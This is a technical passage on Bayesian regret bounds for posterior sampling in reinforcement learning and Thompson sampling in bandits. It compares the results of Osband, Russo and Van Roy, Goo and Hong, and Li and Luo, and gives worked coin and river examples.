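Averaging both sides over the data shows that the sampled environment is as likely to lie outside Cₖ as the true one. For any fixed true environment, Cₖ excludes it with probability at most δ, so the same bound holds on average over the prior. The sampled environment therefore also lies outside Cₖ with probability at most δ.

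An overestimate can never exceed H. The episodes in which M or Mₖ lies outside Cₖ therefore add at most 2δH each to the expected regret, or 2δHK = 2δT in total, which is 2 if δ = 1/T. In all other episodes, M and Mₖ differ by at most two widths, and the sum over visits is the same as before. With the confidence sets constructed for the episodic version of UCRL2, and L = ln(4SAT/δ), the result is

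Bayesian regret ≤ 4HS√(ATL) + 4√(SATL) + 2H²SA + 2

The regret bound for posterior sampling differs from the optimistic bound only in its last term, which is 2 instead of 1. It holds for every prior over environments with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, including priors under which the rewards and transitions of different states are correlated.

Osband and colleagues use a single, looser radius for rewards and transitions, √(14S log(2SAKt)/N), where t is the step at which the episode starts. The true environment lies outside their sets with probability at most 1/K in each episode, so these failures add at most 2H to the regret bound over all episodes. They state the theorem as a growth rate, HS√(AT log(SAT)), and give an explicit version, HS√(30AT log(SAT)), in an appendix. The derivation loses a factor of 2 in an integral and shortens log(2SAKt) to log(SAT), which makes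 the constant 30 too small but doesn't affect the growth rate.

### A confidence set is credible only on average

The last step turned a coverage guarantee into one about posterior probability, but this holds only on average over the data. For a particular dataset, a 95% confidence set may have less than 95% posterior probability.

There are two ways to calculate the probability that the confidence set C excludes the true environment M. If we fix M and average over the data, we get C's miscoverage, which is at most δ for every M. If we fix the data and average over the posterior, we get the posterior probability that M is outside C. Averaging the first quantity over the prior gives the same result as averaging the second over the data, so the posterior probability outside C is at most δ on average, though it can be much larger for particular data.

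The coin example shows how much the posterior probability of a confidence set can vary. The table gives this probability for the 95% Hoeffding interval for 20 tosses, under the Beta(50, 50) prior.

| Heads in 20 tosses | Hoeffding interval | Posterior probability inside | Chance of this result under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 to 0.80 | almost 100% | 16% |
| 16 | 0.50 to 1.00 | 88% | 0.8% |
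| 18 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 26% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.5% | 0.0005% |

After 20 heads, someone with this prior would be almost certain the interval is wrong, since a lucky run from a nearly fair coin is a better explanation than a heavily biased coin. But such data are so rare under the prior that the average posterior probability outside the interval is only about 0.5%.

If the average posterior probability outside C is at most δ, then by Markov's inequality the chance of data that leave more than x of the posterior probability outside C is at most δ/x. For the coin, at most about 5% of results can leave more than 10% outside, and the actual figure is about 2%. With δ = 1/10,000, the chance of leaving more than 1% outside is at most 1%. This bound isn't necessary for the regret proof, which only adds up expected losses.

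Particle physicists have run into the same mismatch when setting limits on event rates. In *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004) note that frequentist intervals are very likely to have different credibility for different observations. They add that, outside a few special cases, no method gives intervals with both constant coverage and constant credibility, whatever the prior. They also prove the reverse of the statement used here: credible intervals have the right coverage on average over the prior. They consider this result of little practical interest for a flat prior over an unlimited range, because very large parameter values then dominate the average. A regret bound has a similar limitation if the prior puts most of its weight on environments the agent will rarely meet.

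### Any sequence of upper bounds will do

Russo and Van Roy had already used the identity for bandits, where it takes a particularly simple form. Let μ(a) be the mean reward of arm a, a* the best arm and aₜ the arm that Thompson sampling pulls at time t. Let Uₜ(a) be any number that the earlier data determine for each arm. Given those data, aₜ and a* have the same distribution, so Uₜ(aₜ) and Uₜ(a*) have the same mean. Adding one and subtracting the other gives

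Bayesian regret = E Σ [ Uₜ(aₜ) − μ(aₜ) ] + E Σ [ μ(a*) − Uₜ(a*) ]

If Uₜ is an upper confidence bound, the second sum is small because μ(a*) rarely exceeds it. The first sum is small once the agent has pulled the arms often enough for Uₜ to come close to μ.

An optimistic bandit algorithm, which pulls the arm with the highest Uₜ, has regret of at most the same two sums. But Uₜ must be the bound that this algorithm uses, so loose bounds lead to bad decisions. For Thompson sampling, the equation holds for every choice of Uₜ, and the agent computes none of them. Russo and Van Roy conclude that posterior sampling depends on the "best possible choice of confidence sets".

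The right-hand side equals the regret for every Uₜ, but the choice of Uₜ affects how small a bound we can prove. If Uₜ is always 1, for example, the second sum is at most zero, but the first grows in proportion to T unless the rewards are close to 1, so the formula still holds but gives no useful bound. Finding a sharper Uₜ would improve the bound for an algorithm that is already running, without any change to the algorithm.

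With A arms and rewards between 0 and 1, they choose

Uₜ(a) = average reward of a + √( (2 + 6 log T) / N )

and cap it at 1. The lower bound subtracts the same width, with 0 as the minimum. For each arm, the probability that its mean ever leaves its interval is at most 1/T, so failures cost at most A over T pulls. Adding up the widths as before gives a Bayesian regret of at most 2A + 4√(AT(2 + 6 log T)) when T is larger than A.

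These intervals treat each arm separately, although the prior can link the arms. Suppose the prior allows only two bandits, each with 100 arms, and every arm's mean differs between them. Pulling any arm then helps to distinguish the two bandits, and Thompson sampling uses this information. The bound still has a factor of √100, as if the agent had to learn about each arm separately.

### The best bound for all priors at once

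Bubeck and Liu removed the logarithm by choosing a different Uₜ:

Uₜ(a) = average reward of a + √( log(T/(AN)) / N )

with the logarithm set to zero once N exceeds T/A. With 10 arms and 10,000 pulls, an arm that the agent has pulled 100 times gets a bonus of 0.15, compared with 0.76 in the formula of Russo and Van Roy. After 1,000 pulls it gets no bonus at all, so Uₜ is just the average reward, which often falls below the true mean.

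The earlier proof counts every failure as the largest possible loss, so a confidence set that fails this often would be no use there. Bubeck and Liu instead bound how far Uₜ falls below μ on average. In any fixed bandit, the expected shortfall for the best arm is at most 6√(A/T) per pull, or 6√(AT) in total. The other sum, of Uₜ(aₜ) − μ(aₜ), is at most 7.6√(AT). Together they give the bound of 14√(AT) for every prior.

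No bound that holds for every prior can grow more slowly than √(AT). Bubeck and Liu note that a result in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, implies that for some priors, any algorithm has Bayesian regret of at least √(AT)/20. As in the lower bounds for MDPs, one arm is slightly better than the rest, here by about √(A/T), and T pulls are too few to find it reliably.

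The constant 14 can be improved. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, prove a bound of √(2AT) for every prior without using confidence sets. In their setting, rewards may change over time in any way the prior allows, and Thompson sampling picks each arm with the posterior probability that it will turn out best in hindsight. They show that a pull can have high expected regret only if it is likely to shift this posterior substantially. They measure the shift with the function F(q) = −2 Σ √q(a), where q(a) is the posterior probability that arm a is best. The expected regret of a pull is at most √(√A × its expected shift). The shifts add up to at most 2√A, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the total regret is at most √(T × √A × 2√A) = √(2AT).

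| Bound on Bayesian regret | Value for A = 10, T = 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Russo and Van Roy, every prior | 9,592 |
| Bubeck and Liu, every prior | 4,427 |
| Lattimore and Szepesvári, every prior | 447 |
| Lower bound for the hardest priors | 16 |

An agent can't lose more than 10,000 here, so the first bound says almost nothing at this scale.

Lattimore and Szepesvári also prove that, in their setting, the best achievable Bayesian regret under the worst prior equals the best achievable worst-case regret. Averaging over a prior can therefore improve on the best achievable worst-case regret only if we restrict the priors or let the bound depend on them.

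### Where the prior drops out

We can now go through the PSRL proof and check what each step uses.

| Step | Reason it holds | Role of the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal values cancel | M and Mₖ have the same distribution given the data | Needed |
| Mₖ lies in Cₖ as often as M does | Same reason | Needed |
| M lies outside Cₖ with probability at most δ | Concentration inequalities in each fixed environment | Replaced by the worst environment |
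| Bellman errors are at most two widths times the range of values | Holds for any two environments in Cₖ | Replaced by the worst pair in the set |
| Widths add up to order S√(AT), up to logarithms | Holds for any sequence of visits | Replaced by the worst trajectory |

The first two steps use the prior only to establish that M and Mₖ have the same distribution, which holds whether the prior is flat or concentrated on a single environment. The other three steps would depend on the shape of the prior, but the proof takes a worst case there, so the final bound depends only on S, A, H and T. Li and Luo describe this translation from frequentist concentration to Bayesian intervals as prior-free.

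The proof loses the most information when it bounds regret by the widths of the confidence sets. PSRL's regret depends on the distance between M and Mₖ, which are two independent draws from the posterior. Under a concentrated prior they are close together from the start, but the proof uses only that both lie in Cₖ. For a coin with equal numbers of heads and tails so far, we can compare the average distance between two posterior draws with the distance a 95% Hoeffding interval allows.

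| Tosses | Allowed by the Hoeffding interval | Average distance, uniform prior | Average distance, Beta(50, 50) prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.051 |
| 2,000 | 0.061 | 0.013 | 0.012 |

After 20 tosses, the interval overstates the average distance by a factor of 5 under the uniform prior and a factor of 12 under the Beta(50, 50) prior. After 2,000 tosses, both factors are about 5. The choice of prior then hardly matters, and the remaining factor comes from using a 95% limit in place of an average. Ignoring the prior in a proof therefore loosens the bound most early in learning.

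Regret bounds obtained from Russo and Van Roy's decomposition can still depend on the prior. In one of their two examples, the mean reward of each arm is a weighted sum of d known features, and most of the unknown weights may be zero. The available confidence sets give a regret bound that depends on n, the number of nonzero weights. Since n varies between environments, averaging over the prior leaves E√(ndT) in the bound, up to logarithms, which is smaller for priors that favour few nonzero weights. Similarly, averaging the UCRL2 bound over a prior leaves the expected diameter in the bound, which is smaller for priors that favour small diameters.

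In the second example, the mean rewards have a joint Gaussian prior, and Uₜ is the posterior mean plus a multiple of the posterior standard deviation. Uₜ is therefore close to the posterior mean wherever the prior is informative. The resulting regret bound contains the maximum information that T pulls could provide about the mean rewards, which depends on the variances and correlations in the prior. The posterior itself guarantees that μ(a*) rarely exceeds Uₜ(a*), so the argument doesn't take a worst case over environments. It does require a prior whose posterior we can describe precisely, whereas Hoeffding's inequality works for any prior.

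### What the RiverSwim simulation tests

Osband and colleagues compared PSRL with UCRL2 on RiverSwim and on random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions. They used a version of UCRL2 adapted to episodes where appropriate, with δ = 0.05. The table gives total regret over 10,000 steps.

| Environment | Resets | PSRL | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | Every 20 steps | 68.8 | 1,260 |
| RiverSwim | None | 106 | 3,640 |
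| Random MDPs | Every 20 steps | 10,400 | 59,200 |
| Random MDPs | None | 7,300 | 113,000 |

The regret bound can't explain these results. For RiverSwim with 20-step episodes, the explicit bound HS√(30AT log(SAT)) is about 318,000, or roughly 780,000 with the missing factors restored, but the agent's regret can't exceed 10,000. A suitably modified UCRL2 has a bound of the same order, yet its regret was 18 times that of PSRL.

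A more likely explanation is that UCRL2 uses the confidence sets to choose its policy, while posterior sampling uses them only in the regret proof. The sets allow the estimates for every state and action to be wrong in the most favourable direction at once, so UCRL2 keeps exploring until it has ruled out even very unlikely combinations of errors.

The random MDPs come closer to the theorem's setting because they were drawn from the prior that PSRL used. On these MDPs, the advantage with 20-step episodes was smaller, a factor of about 6. They still break one of the theorem's assumptions, because the normal-gamma prior on rewards allows mean rewards outside the range from 0 to 1. This is how the regret could exceed the number of steps.

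RiverSwim was chosen because it requires efficient exploration, not drawn from the prior. PSRL started from a Dirichlet prior with parameter 1/S for each next state, which allows a jump from any state to any other, but a swimmer in RiverSwim can only stay put or reach a neighbouring state. Though wrong in this respect, the prior was still helpful because, with such small parameters, most of its draws concentrate the transition probability on one or two next states, much as RiverSwim does. The low regret shows that PSRL can do well with a prior that doesn't match the environment. The theorem doesn't predict this, since both uses of the identity assume that the true environment came from the prior.

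## Reaching the best possible rate without assumptions on the prior

When transition probabilities are the same at every step, the HS√(AT) bound for PSRL is a factor of √(HS) above the minimax rate, √(HSAT). No bound that holds for every prior can go below that rate, because the proofs of the lower bounds pick a hard environment at random, and this random choice is itself a prior, as Goo and Hong point out. UCBVI closed the gap for optimistic algorithms in 2017, but the gap stayed open for PSRL with an arbitrary prior until 2026.

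### Borrowing the bound of an optimistic algorithm

An obvious first attempt is to take over UCBVI's bound. Osband and Van Roy have a general theorem for such transfers. Suppose an optimistic algorithm has regret of at most f(S, A, H, T, δ) with probability at least 1 − δ in every environment, and the proof follows the four-step recipe for optimism. If the environment comes from PSRL's prior, then

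Bayesian regret of PSRL ≤ 2 f(S, A, H, T, 1/T) + 2

The factor of 2 comes from comparing PSRL with the optimistic algorithm. The value PSRL predicts differs from the value the optimistic algorithm would have predicted, which differs from what PSRL earns. The optimistic proof shows that each difference totals at most f over all episodes. PSRL doesn't construct confidence sets, so the theorem also applies to optimistic algorithms that nobody has found yet or that would take too long to run.

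The recipe does not apply to UCBVI because UCBVI has no confidence set of environments. A bonus large enough to cover the error along V*, the true environment's optimal value function, doesn't limit a sampled environment's error along its own value function.

Osband and Van Roy also argued that an optimistic algorithm as efficient as PSRL would probably be computationally intractable, because it would have to optimise over confidence sets with complicated shapes. UCBVI doesn't use confidence sets of environments, so it avoids this problem but also falls outside the transfer theorem. Azar and colleagues note that each episode of UCBVI takes about as much computation as solving a known MDP.

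### A sampled environment and its own values

The transition part of PSRL's one-step error is Σ (pₖ(s') − p(s')) Uₕ₊₁(s'), where pₖ and Uₕ₊₁ both come from the sampled environment, so a different draw of pₖ can also change Uₕ₊₁. In the two-state river, an agent on the near bank with two steps left expects 0.4 if it drew p = 1/10, but 0.6 if it drew p = 1/2. Even when transition probabilities can differ between steps, a prior that correlates the steps creates the same dependence, because a high draw for one step tends to come with high draws for later steps.

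As in the proof for UCRL2, the L1 distance allows for this dependence but adds a factor of √S. No sharper inequality that covers all value functions at once can avoid this factor. *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables* (Qian, Fruit and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a uniform p and many visits, the largest error over all value functions between 0 and H grows on average like √S.

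A proof that allows for the worst value function at every step therefore gives a bound with an extra factor of √S. A proof of a tighter bound has to use something more specific about how pₖ and Uₕ₊₁ depend on each other.

### Independent Dirichlet priors

Osband and Van Roy dealt with the dependence by restricting the prior to an independent Dirichlet distribution on the transition probabilities of each state-action pair. After n visits to a pair, its posterior is also Dirichlet, with parameters that sum to n plus the sum of the prior's parameters.

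The main tool is a theorem from *Gaussian-Dirichlet Posterior Dominance in Sequential Learning* (Osband and Van Roy, 2017). It applies when v is a fixed function with values between 0 and 1 and P is drawn from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters add up to m, with m at least 2. The theorem compares Σ P(s') v(s') with a Gaussian that has variance 1/m and the same mean. For every convex, increasing function u, the expected value of u is at least as large for the Gaussian, so the Gaussian is more spread out. For example, if a coin's probability of heads has a Beta(50, 50) distribution, its standard deviation is about 0.05, while the matching Gaussian's is 0.1.

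The variance 1/m does not depend on S. For values between 0 and H, the error from sampling is then of order H/√n up to logarithms, and adding it up over visits gives

Bayesian regret ≤ 10H√(SAT log(4SAT))

This is a factor of √S better than the bound for arbitrary priors.

The argument is simplest when transition probabilities may change from step to step and the prior makes all steps independent. The draw of pₖ for step h then carries no information about later steps, so Uₕ₊₁ can be treated as fixed and the dominance theorem applies directly. However, Osband and Van Roy assume the same transition probabilities at every step, so Uₕ₊₁ depends on pₖ because an agent may return to the same state-action pair later in the episode.

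Their proof handles this by replacing the error with its maximum over all value functions and then applying the dominance theorem, which covers only a fixed value function. But this maximum grows like √S. Qian and colleagues raised this objection to a similar lemma by Agrawal and Jia, and add that their analysis also holds for Dirichlet draws. The proof as written therefore has a gap when S is large. Goo and Hong still list the theorem as an established result, and their own bound implies the same rate for large T when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

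The bound assumes a Dirichlet prior, but it is the same whether that prior is flat or very informative. For example, suppose the prior carries as much weight as 1,000 observed transitions and the agent has made 100 real visits. The matching Gaussian has a standard deviation of H/√1,100, or about 0.03H. The proof uses only the number of real visits, minus 2, which gives H/√98, or about 0.10H.

### The conjectured rate and the chain experiment

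The Dirichlet bound is a factor of √H above the minimax rate. Osband and Van Roy conjectured that PSRL reaches √(HSAT) under independent Dirichlet priors because, as in UCBVI's proof, a large loss at one step leaves less to lose at later steps.

To test the conjecture, they designed Gaussian PSRL, an algorithm that should not benefit from this effect. It plans with its best estimates of the rewards and transitions and adds independent Gaussian noise to the value of each action at each step, with standard deviation (H + 1)/√(n − 2) after n visits. The argument for H√(SAT) also covers this algorithm, but the conjectured saving does not apply because the noise is independent across steps and can be large at all of them.

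The test environment is a chain of N states with episodes of N steps, so S = H = N. The agent starts at one end and can go left or right. Going right at every step is the best policy, and every other policy has an expected reward of zero. The learning time is the number of episodes K it takes for the average regret per episode to fall to 0.1.

Each regret rate predicts how the learning time grows with N. If regret is of order HS√(AT), the average per episode is HS√(AHK)/K = HS√(AH/K). Setting this equal to 0.1 makes K proportional to H³S²A, or N⁵ for two actions. On a plot of log K against log N, this is a line with slope 5.

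| Algorithm | Regret rate | Predicted slope | Predicted growth in learning time from N = 10 to N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | HS√(AT) | 5 | 100,000-fold |
| Gaussian PSRL | H√(SAT) | 4 | 10,000-fold |
| PSRL | √(HSAT) | 3 | 1,000-fold |

Osband and Van Roy ran the algorithms on chains with N from 2 to 100, using ten random seeds and up to ten million episodes each. The measured slopes matched the predictions almost exactly, and every run of PSRL and Gaussian PSRL found the best policy.

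This supports the conjecture, but only for one family of environments. S and H grow together along the chain, so we can't tell from a slope of 3 how much each contributes to the growth. As with RiverSwim, the chain was chosen for its difficulty, so a Bayesian bound doesn't apply to it.

Researchers later reached the minimax rate with modified versions of posterior sampling. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* presents these as a response to the hard environments that a Bayesian guarantee does not cover. The algorithm in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (2022) draws several sets of transition probabilities from a widened posterior and uses the most optimistic one, which gives regret of order √(SAH³K). These results don't apply to PSRL itself, which draws once from the ordinary posterior.

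### Comparing both environments with the data

Goo and Hong analyse unmodified PSRL with any prior. In their main theorem, transition probabilities may change from step to step, so the minimax rate is H√(SAT), or √(SAH³K) in terms of the number of episodes K. N now counts visits to a state-action pair at a particular step of the episode.

The proof begins in the usual way. The optimal values of the true and sampled environments cancel on average, which leaves the sum of one-step errors. Goo and Hong then insert the observed frequencies p̂ between pₖ and p. With U for Uₕ₊₁ and V* for V*ₕ₊₁, this gives

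```
Σ (pₖ − p) U  =  Σ (pₖ − p̂) U            sampled term
              +  Σ (p̂ − p) V*            true term
              +  Σ (p̂ − p) (U − V*)      mismatch term
```

UCBVI's proof also contains the true term and the mismatch term. The sampled term is specific to PSRL and contains the troublesome dependence between pₖ and U.

V* also depends on the true environment p, but this causes no problem because both are fixed before any data arrive. Given the data, the sampled environment pₖ has the same distribution as p, so a statement that rarely fails for p and V* should also rarely fail for pₖ and U. To use this, we need a confidence set whose condition on each environment uses that environment's own value function.

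### Confidence sets that use each environment's own values

An environment M' belongs to Goo and Hong's set Cₖ if it passes the following tests on the data so far:

- Its mean rewards and individual transition probabilities are close to the observed averages.
- Its prediction for the average value of the next state is close to the average over the next states that the agent actually reached, with both averages computed from the optimal value function of M'.

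To apply the test of values to the two-state river, suppose 12 of 100 swims at step 1 have reached the far bank. In an environment with p = 1/2, the far bank has value 2 and the near bank has value 0.6, so the expected value of the next state is 1.3. With these values, the observed next states average 0.12 × 2 + 0.88 × 0.6 = 0.768. This is about 12 standard errors below 1.3, so the environment fails the test.

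In an environment with p = 1/10, the near bank has value 0.4 and the predicted average is 0.56. The observed average is now 0.592, which is less than one standard error away, so the environment passes the test. In general, an environment passes if the difference is at most a certain number of standard errors plus a correction of order H/N, up to logarithmic factors.

For any fixed environment, the value function is also fixed, so a version of Bernstein's inequality that uses the observed variance applies without a factor of √S. Goo and Hong choose the widths so that the true environment fails a test in any of the K episodes with probability at most 1/(4K). They don't need the inequalities to hold for all possible environments at once, because the confidence set only has to contain the true one.

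The data determine Cₖ, so the sampled environment is as likely to lie outside it as the true one. Whenever the sampled environment lies inside, the test of values directly bounds the sampled term, even though pₖ and U depend on each other. PSRL never computes these sets, but an optimistic algorithm would have to search them for the most rewarding environment. That search looks difficult because an environment's membership in a set depends on its optimal value function.

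### Why the mismatch term stays small

When both environments lie in Cₖ, the sampled term is of order √(Var(U)/N) and the true term of order √(Var(V*)/N), up to logarithms and corrections of order SH/N. Var is the variance over next states under the true transition probabilities. The function in the mismatch term, U − V*, depends on the data even if we fix the true environment. Goo and Hong bound this term for all value functions at once, which gives order √(S · Var(U − V*)/N). The factor √S now multiplies only the spread of U − V*.

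To bound the spread, they use an identity for variances along the agent's path. Take any functions vₕ with values between −H and H and with v = 0 after the last step. The variance of vₕ₊₁ at the next state is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. When we add up the variances over an episode, the mean square from one step pairs with the squared mean from the next. Since x² − y² is at most 2H|x − y| for numbers between −H and H, this leads to

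E Σ Var(vₕ₊₁) ≤ 2H · E Σ | vₕ(s) − Σ p(s') vₕ₊₁(s') |

The right-hand side adds up the average change in v from each step to the next. For U, this change is the reward plus the one-step transition error. For V*, it is the reward plus the loss from choosing a worse action. Rewards can add up to H over an episode, so both bounds include a term of 2H² per episode that doesn't shrink as the agent learns.

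In U − V*, the rewards cancel except for the error in the sampled reward. The remaining bound is 2H times the sum of the one-step errors and the episode's regret. Both become small as the agent learns.

The difference can be large in the river example. Suppose the true p is 1/10 and the agent has drawn p = 1/2, so it swims at steps 1 and 2.

| Function | Sum of next-state variances over the episode |
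|---|---|
| Sampled values, U | 0.228 |
| True optimal values, V* | 0.282 |
| Difference, U − V* | 0.0036 |

The far bank has the same value in both environments, and the near bank's value differs by only 0.2 at step 2 and not at all at step 3. The difference between U and V* therefore varies very little, although U and V* each vary a lot.

A simpler proof could bound the variance of U − V* by twice the sum of the variances of U and V*. In this example, that bound is 1.02, almost 300 times the actual variance. Over K episodes, it would leave a total of order KH² in the mismatch term and bring the factor √S back into the leading term of the regret bound.

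### An inequality with the error on both sides

Let W be the expected total size of the transition errors over K episodes. The Bayesian regret is at most W plus smaller terms for reward errors and for failures of the confidence sets. The sum of 1/N over all visits is of order SAH times a logarithm. Combining this with the variance bounds by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, we get

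W ≤ √(SAH³K) + √(S²AH² · W) + S²AH²

The first term comes from the variances of U and V*, which are of order H² in every episode. The second comes from the mismatch, whose variance is bounded by the errors in W.

W appears on both sides, but only under a square root on the right, so the inequality still limits it. For example, W ≤ 1,000 + √(100W) forces W to be at most about 1,370. In general, √(bW) ≤ W/2 + b/2. Applying this with b = S²AH² and collecting the W terms on the left gives

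W ≤ 2√(SAH³K) + 3S²AH²

With constants and logarithms restored, Goo and Hong's theorem states that for every prior and every K,

Bayesian regret ≤ C√(SAH³K · βL) + C·S²AH² · βL

where β = log(c·S²AHK²), L = 2 + log K, and C and c are fixed constants. The leading term matches the minimax rate up to logarithms. The extra factor of √S now appears only in the second term, which grows only logarithmically with K. The leading term dominates once K is larger than about S³AH, again up to logarithms.

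If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the agent can pool its data from all steps. The leading term then falls to H√(SAK) = √(HSAT), with an additional term of order SAH(S + H). Osband and Van Roy conjectured this rate in 2017, and for rewards between 0 and 1 it holds without their assumption of independent Dirichlet priors.

The bound gives little information about short runs. With S = 6, A = 2 and H = 20 in the setting with changing transition probabilities, it falls below the largest possible loss, HK, only after about 1.2 million episodes, even if C and c are set to 1. Zhang and colleagues' optimistic algorithm reaches the minimax rate for any number of episodes. Whether PSRL does too remains an open question.

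### Transition probabilities with few unknowns

A bound that grows with the number of states S is of little use when S is very large. In a linear-mixture MDP, the transition probabilities at each step are weighted sums of d known functions, and the agent only has to learn the d weights. For instance, the functions could be the transition probabilities of a river under d different currents.

Goo and Hong prove that PSRL has Bayesian regret of order d√(H³K) in such environments, up to logarithmic factors, for any joint prior over the weights. This bound matches the minimax rate and does not depend on the number of states. It is smaller than the leading term of the general bound when d² is less than SA. The theorem assumes known, deterministic rewards and bounded weights and features. Li and Luo's earlier bound for this setting is larger by a factor of √H and requires the weights at different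 steps to be independent.

This proof doesn't need the observed frequencies as a reference. The agent knows U before it sees the next state, so the value of that state under U is a noisy measurement whose mean is linear in the unknown weights. The confidence sets contain the weights that fit past measurements well enough. The same variance identity, applied to U alone, leads to another inequality with W on both sides.

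### Results by assumption on the prior

The table compares the bounds for PSRL in environments without linear structure, leaving out logarithms and terms that don't grow with T. Moradipari and co-authors' bound comes from an information-theoretic argument and can be smaller for some priors.

| Result | Assumption on the prior | Transition probabilities | Bayesian regret | Factor above minimax rate |
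|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | None | Same at every step | HS√(AT) | √(HS) |
| Osband and Van Roy | Independent Dirichlet | Same at every step | H√(SAT) | √H |
| Goo and Hong | None | Same at every step | √(HSAT) | 1 |
| Moradipari and co-authors | Independent steps and components, plus regularity conditions | May change | Up to √(H³SAT) | Up to √H |
| Goo and Hong | None | May change | H√(SAT) | 1 |

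Like the earlier bounds for PSRL, Goo and Hong's theorem assumes an environment drawn from the agent's prior, exact posterior sampling and exact planning. The starting state may be random, but if it carries information about the environment, the agent has to update its posterior before sampling an environment. Exact planning is feasible for a small MDP. Exact sampling is easy for independent Dirichlet priors but can be hard for the correlated priors that the theorem newly covers. Goo and Hong leave approximate sampling and planning to future work.

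## Bounds that shrink with the variance of the prior

Goo and Hong's bound does not depend on how much the agent knows at the start. A bound that shrinks as the prior narrows needs a measure of uncertainty that starts from the prior. Li and Luo use the posterior variance as this measure.

### One unknown mean

Suppose an arm has an unknown mean reward θ with a Gaussian prior of variance v, and each pull returns θ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The prior contributes 1/v to the inverse of the posterior variance, and each observation adds 1. After n observations, the posterior variance is therefore

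vₙ = v / (1 + nv)

The prior is worth as much as 1/v observations. With v = 0.001, it takes 1,000 pulls to halve the variance.

To bound regret, we need the sum of these variances over T pulls. Since 1 + vₙ = (1 + (n + 1)v) / (1 + nv), the logarithms of 1 + vₙ cancel in pairs when we add them up, which leaves log(1 + Tv). For x between 0 and 1, x is at most 2 log(1 + x), so for v up to 1

v₀ + v₁ + … + v_{T−1} ≤ 2 log(1 + Tv)

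The table shows that the sum is usually close to the logarithm itself.

| Prior variance v | Posterior variance after 1,000 pulls | Sum of variances over 1,000 pulls | log(1 + 1,000v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 7.49 | 6.91 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0000099 | 0.00995 | 0.00995 |

Errors are about the size of a standard deviation, not a variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the T standard deviations sum to at most √(2T log(1 + Tv)). This bound has the usual √T growth but goes to zero as v does. The information that T pulls provide about θ is ½ log(1 + Tv), the quantity that appears in Russo and Van Roy's Gaussian example.

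### Environments with d unknown weights

Li and Luo carry this calculation over to linear-mixture MDPs, where each transition probability is a weighted sum of d known functions. After action a in state s at step h, the probability of reaching state s' is

p(s') = θₕ,₁ φ₁(s') + … + θₕ,d φ_d(s')

The functions φᵢ may depend on h, s and a, and the unknown weights θₕ can differ from step to step. The number of states can be infinite.

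For example, suppose a river's current is a mixture of two known currents. A swim succeeds with probability 1/10 under the first and 1/2 under the second. If the far bank is worth 2 and the near bank 0.6, the average value of the next state is 0.74 under the first current, 1.3 under the second, and 1.02 under an equal mixture. In general, the average of a value function U at the next state is the inner product ⟨θₕ, X⟩, where θₕ is the vector of weights and Xᵢ = Σ φᵢ(s') U(s'). The vector X is the direction in which the agent needs to know the weights. Li and Luo assume that the functions φᵢ are scaled so that X has length at most H.

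The uncertainty about θₕ is now described by a d × d covariance matrix Γ, with the variances of the weights on its diagonal. The variance of the prediction ⟨θₕ, X⟩ is XᵀΓX. An agent can be sure of the weights in one direction and unsure in another, and only uncertainty along the directions it uses can affect its predictions.

### Errors in a direction that depends on the sample

As in the earlier proofs for PSRL, the optimal values of the true and sampled environments cancel on average, which leaves the sum of the one-step errors ⟨θ̂ₕ − θₕ, X⟩. Here θ̂ₕ and θₕ are the sampled and true weight vectors, and X is computed from the sampled environment's values.

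If X were independent of θ̂ₕ and θₕ, the variance of this error would be 2XᵀΓX, since both weight vectors have covariance Γ given the data. But the agent chooses actions that look good under θ̂ₕ, so it tends to visit states and actions where the sampled value of what comes next is too high. The decoupling lemma bounds the error despite this dependence, with an extra factor of d.

The proof takes a few lines. Let D be any random vector with mean zero and covariance Γ, and let X be any random vector, however it depends on D. Measure both along the eigenvectors of Γ, so that the components of D have variances γ₁, …, γ_d and no correlation. Then

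```
E|⟨D, X⟩|  ≤  Σ E|Dᵢ Xᵢ|
           ≤  Σ √( γᵢ · E[Xᵢ²] )
           ≤  √( d · Σ γᵢ E[Xᵢ²] )
           =  √( d · E[XᵀΓX] )
```

The second line applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each component, and the third applies it to the sum of d terms. With D = θ̂ₕ − θₕ, which has covariance 2Γ, the bound is √(2d · E[XᵀΓX]).

The factor of d arises because the lemma allows X to depend on D in the worst possible way. Suppose D is Gaussian with d = 10 and variance v in every direction. If X is a unit vector that always points along D, the average error is 3.08√v, close to the lemma's bound of 3.16√v. If X is a unit vector independent of D, the average error is only 0.80√v. The lemma gives the same bound in both cases, so it overstates the error in the independent case by a factor of about four.

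The argument comes from work on bandits, and Li and Luo credit its use of an orthonormal basis to *An Improved Regret Bound for Thompson Sampling in the Gaussian Linear Bandit* (Kalkanlı and Özgür, 2020). The earlier bandit results bound the average of ⟨D, X⟩, in which positive and negative errors can cancel. Li and Luo instead bound the average of |⟨D, X⟩|, which they need to study the variance of the sampled values.

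The main theorem also assumes that the weights at different steps are independent under the prior. The path to step h then carries no new information about θₕ, so the proof can replace θₕ with its posterior mean in the average error. The vector D is now θ̂ₕ minus that mean, and its covariance is Γ instead of 2Γ, which removes a factor of √2.

### How fast the posterior variance falls

After the agent moves to a new state s', the value U(s') is a noisy measurement of ⟨θₕ, X⟩. Let σ² be the average variance of the noise, which comes from the randomness of the transition. Li and Luo's variance-reduction theorem states that, on average over the outcome,

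new Γ ≤ Γ − ΓXXᵀΓ / (σ² + XᵀΓX)

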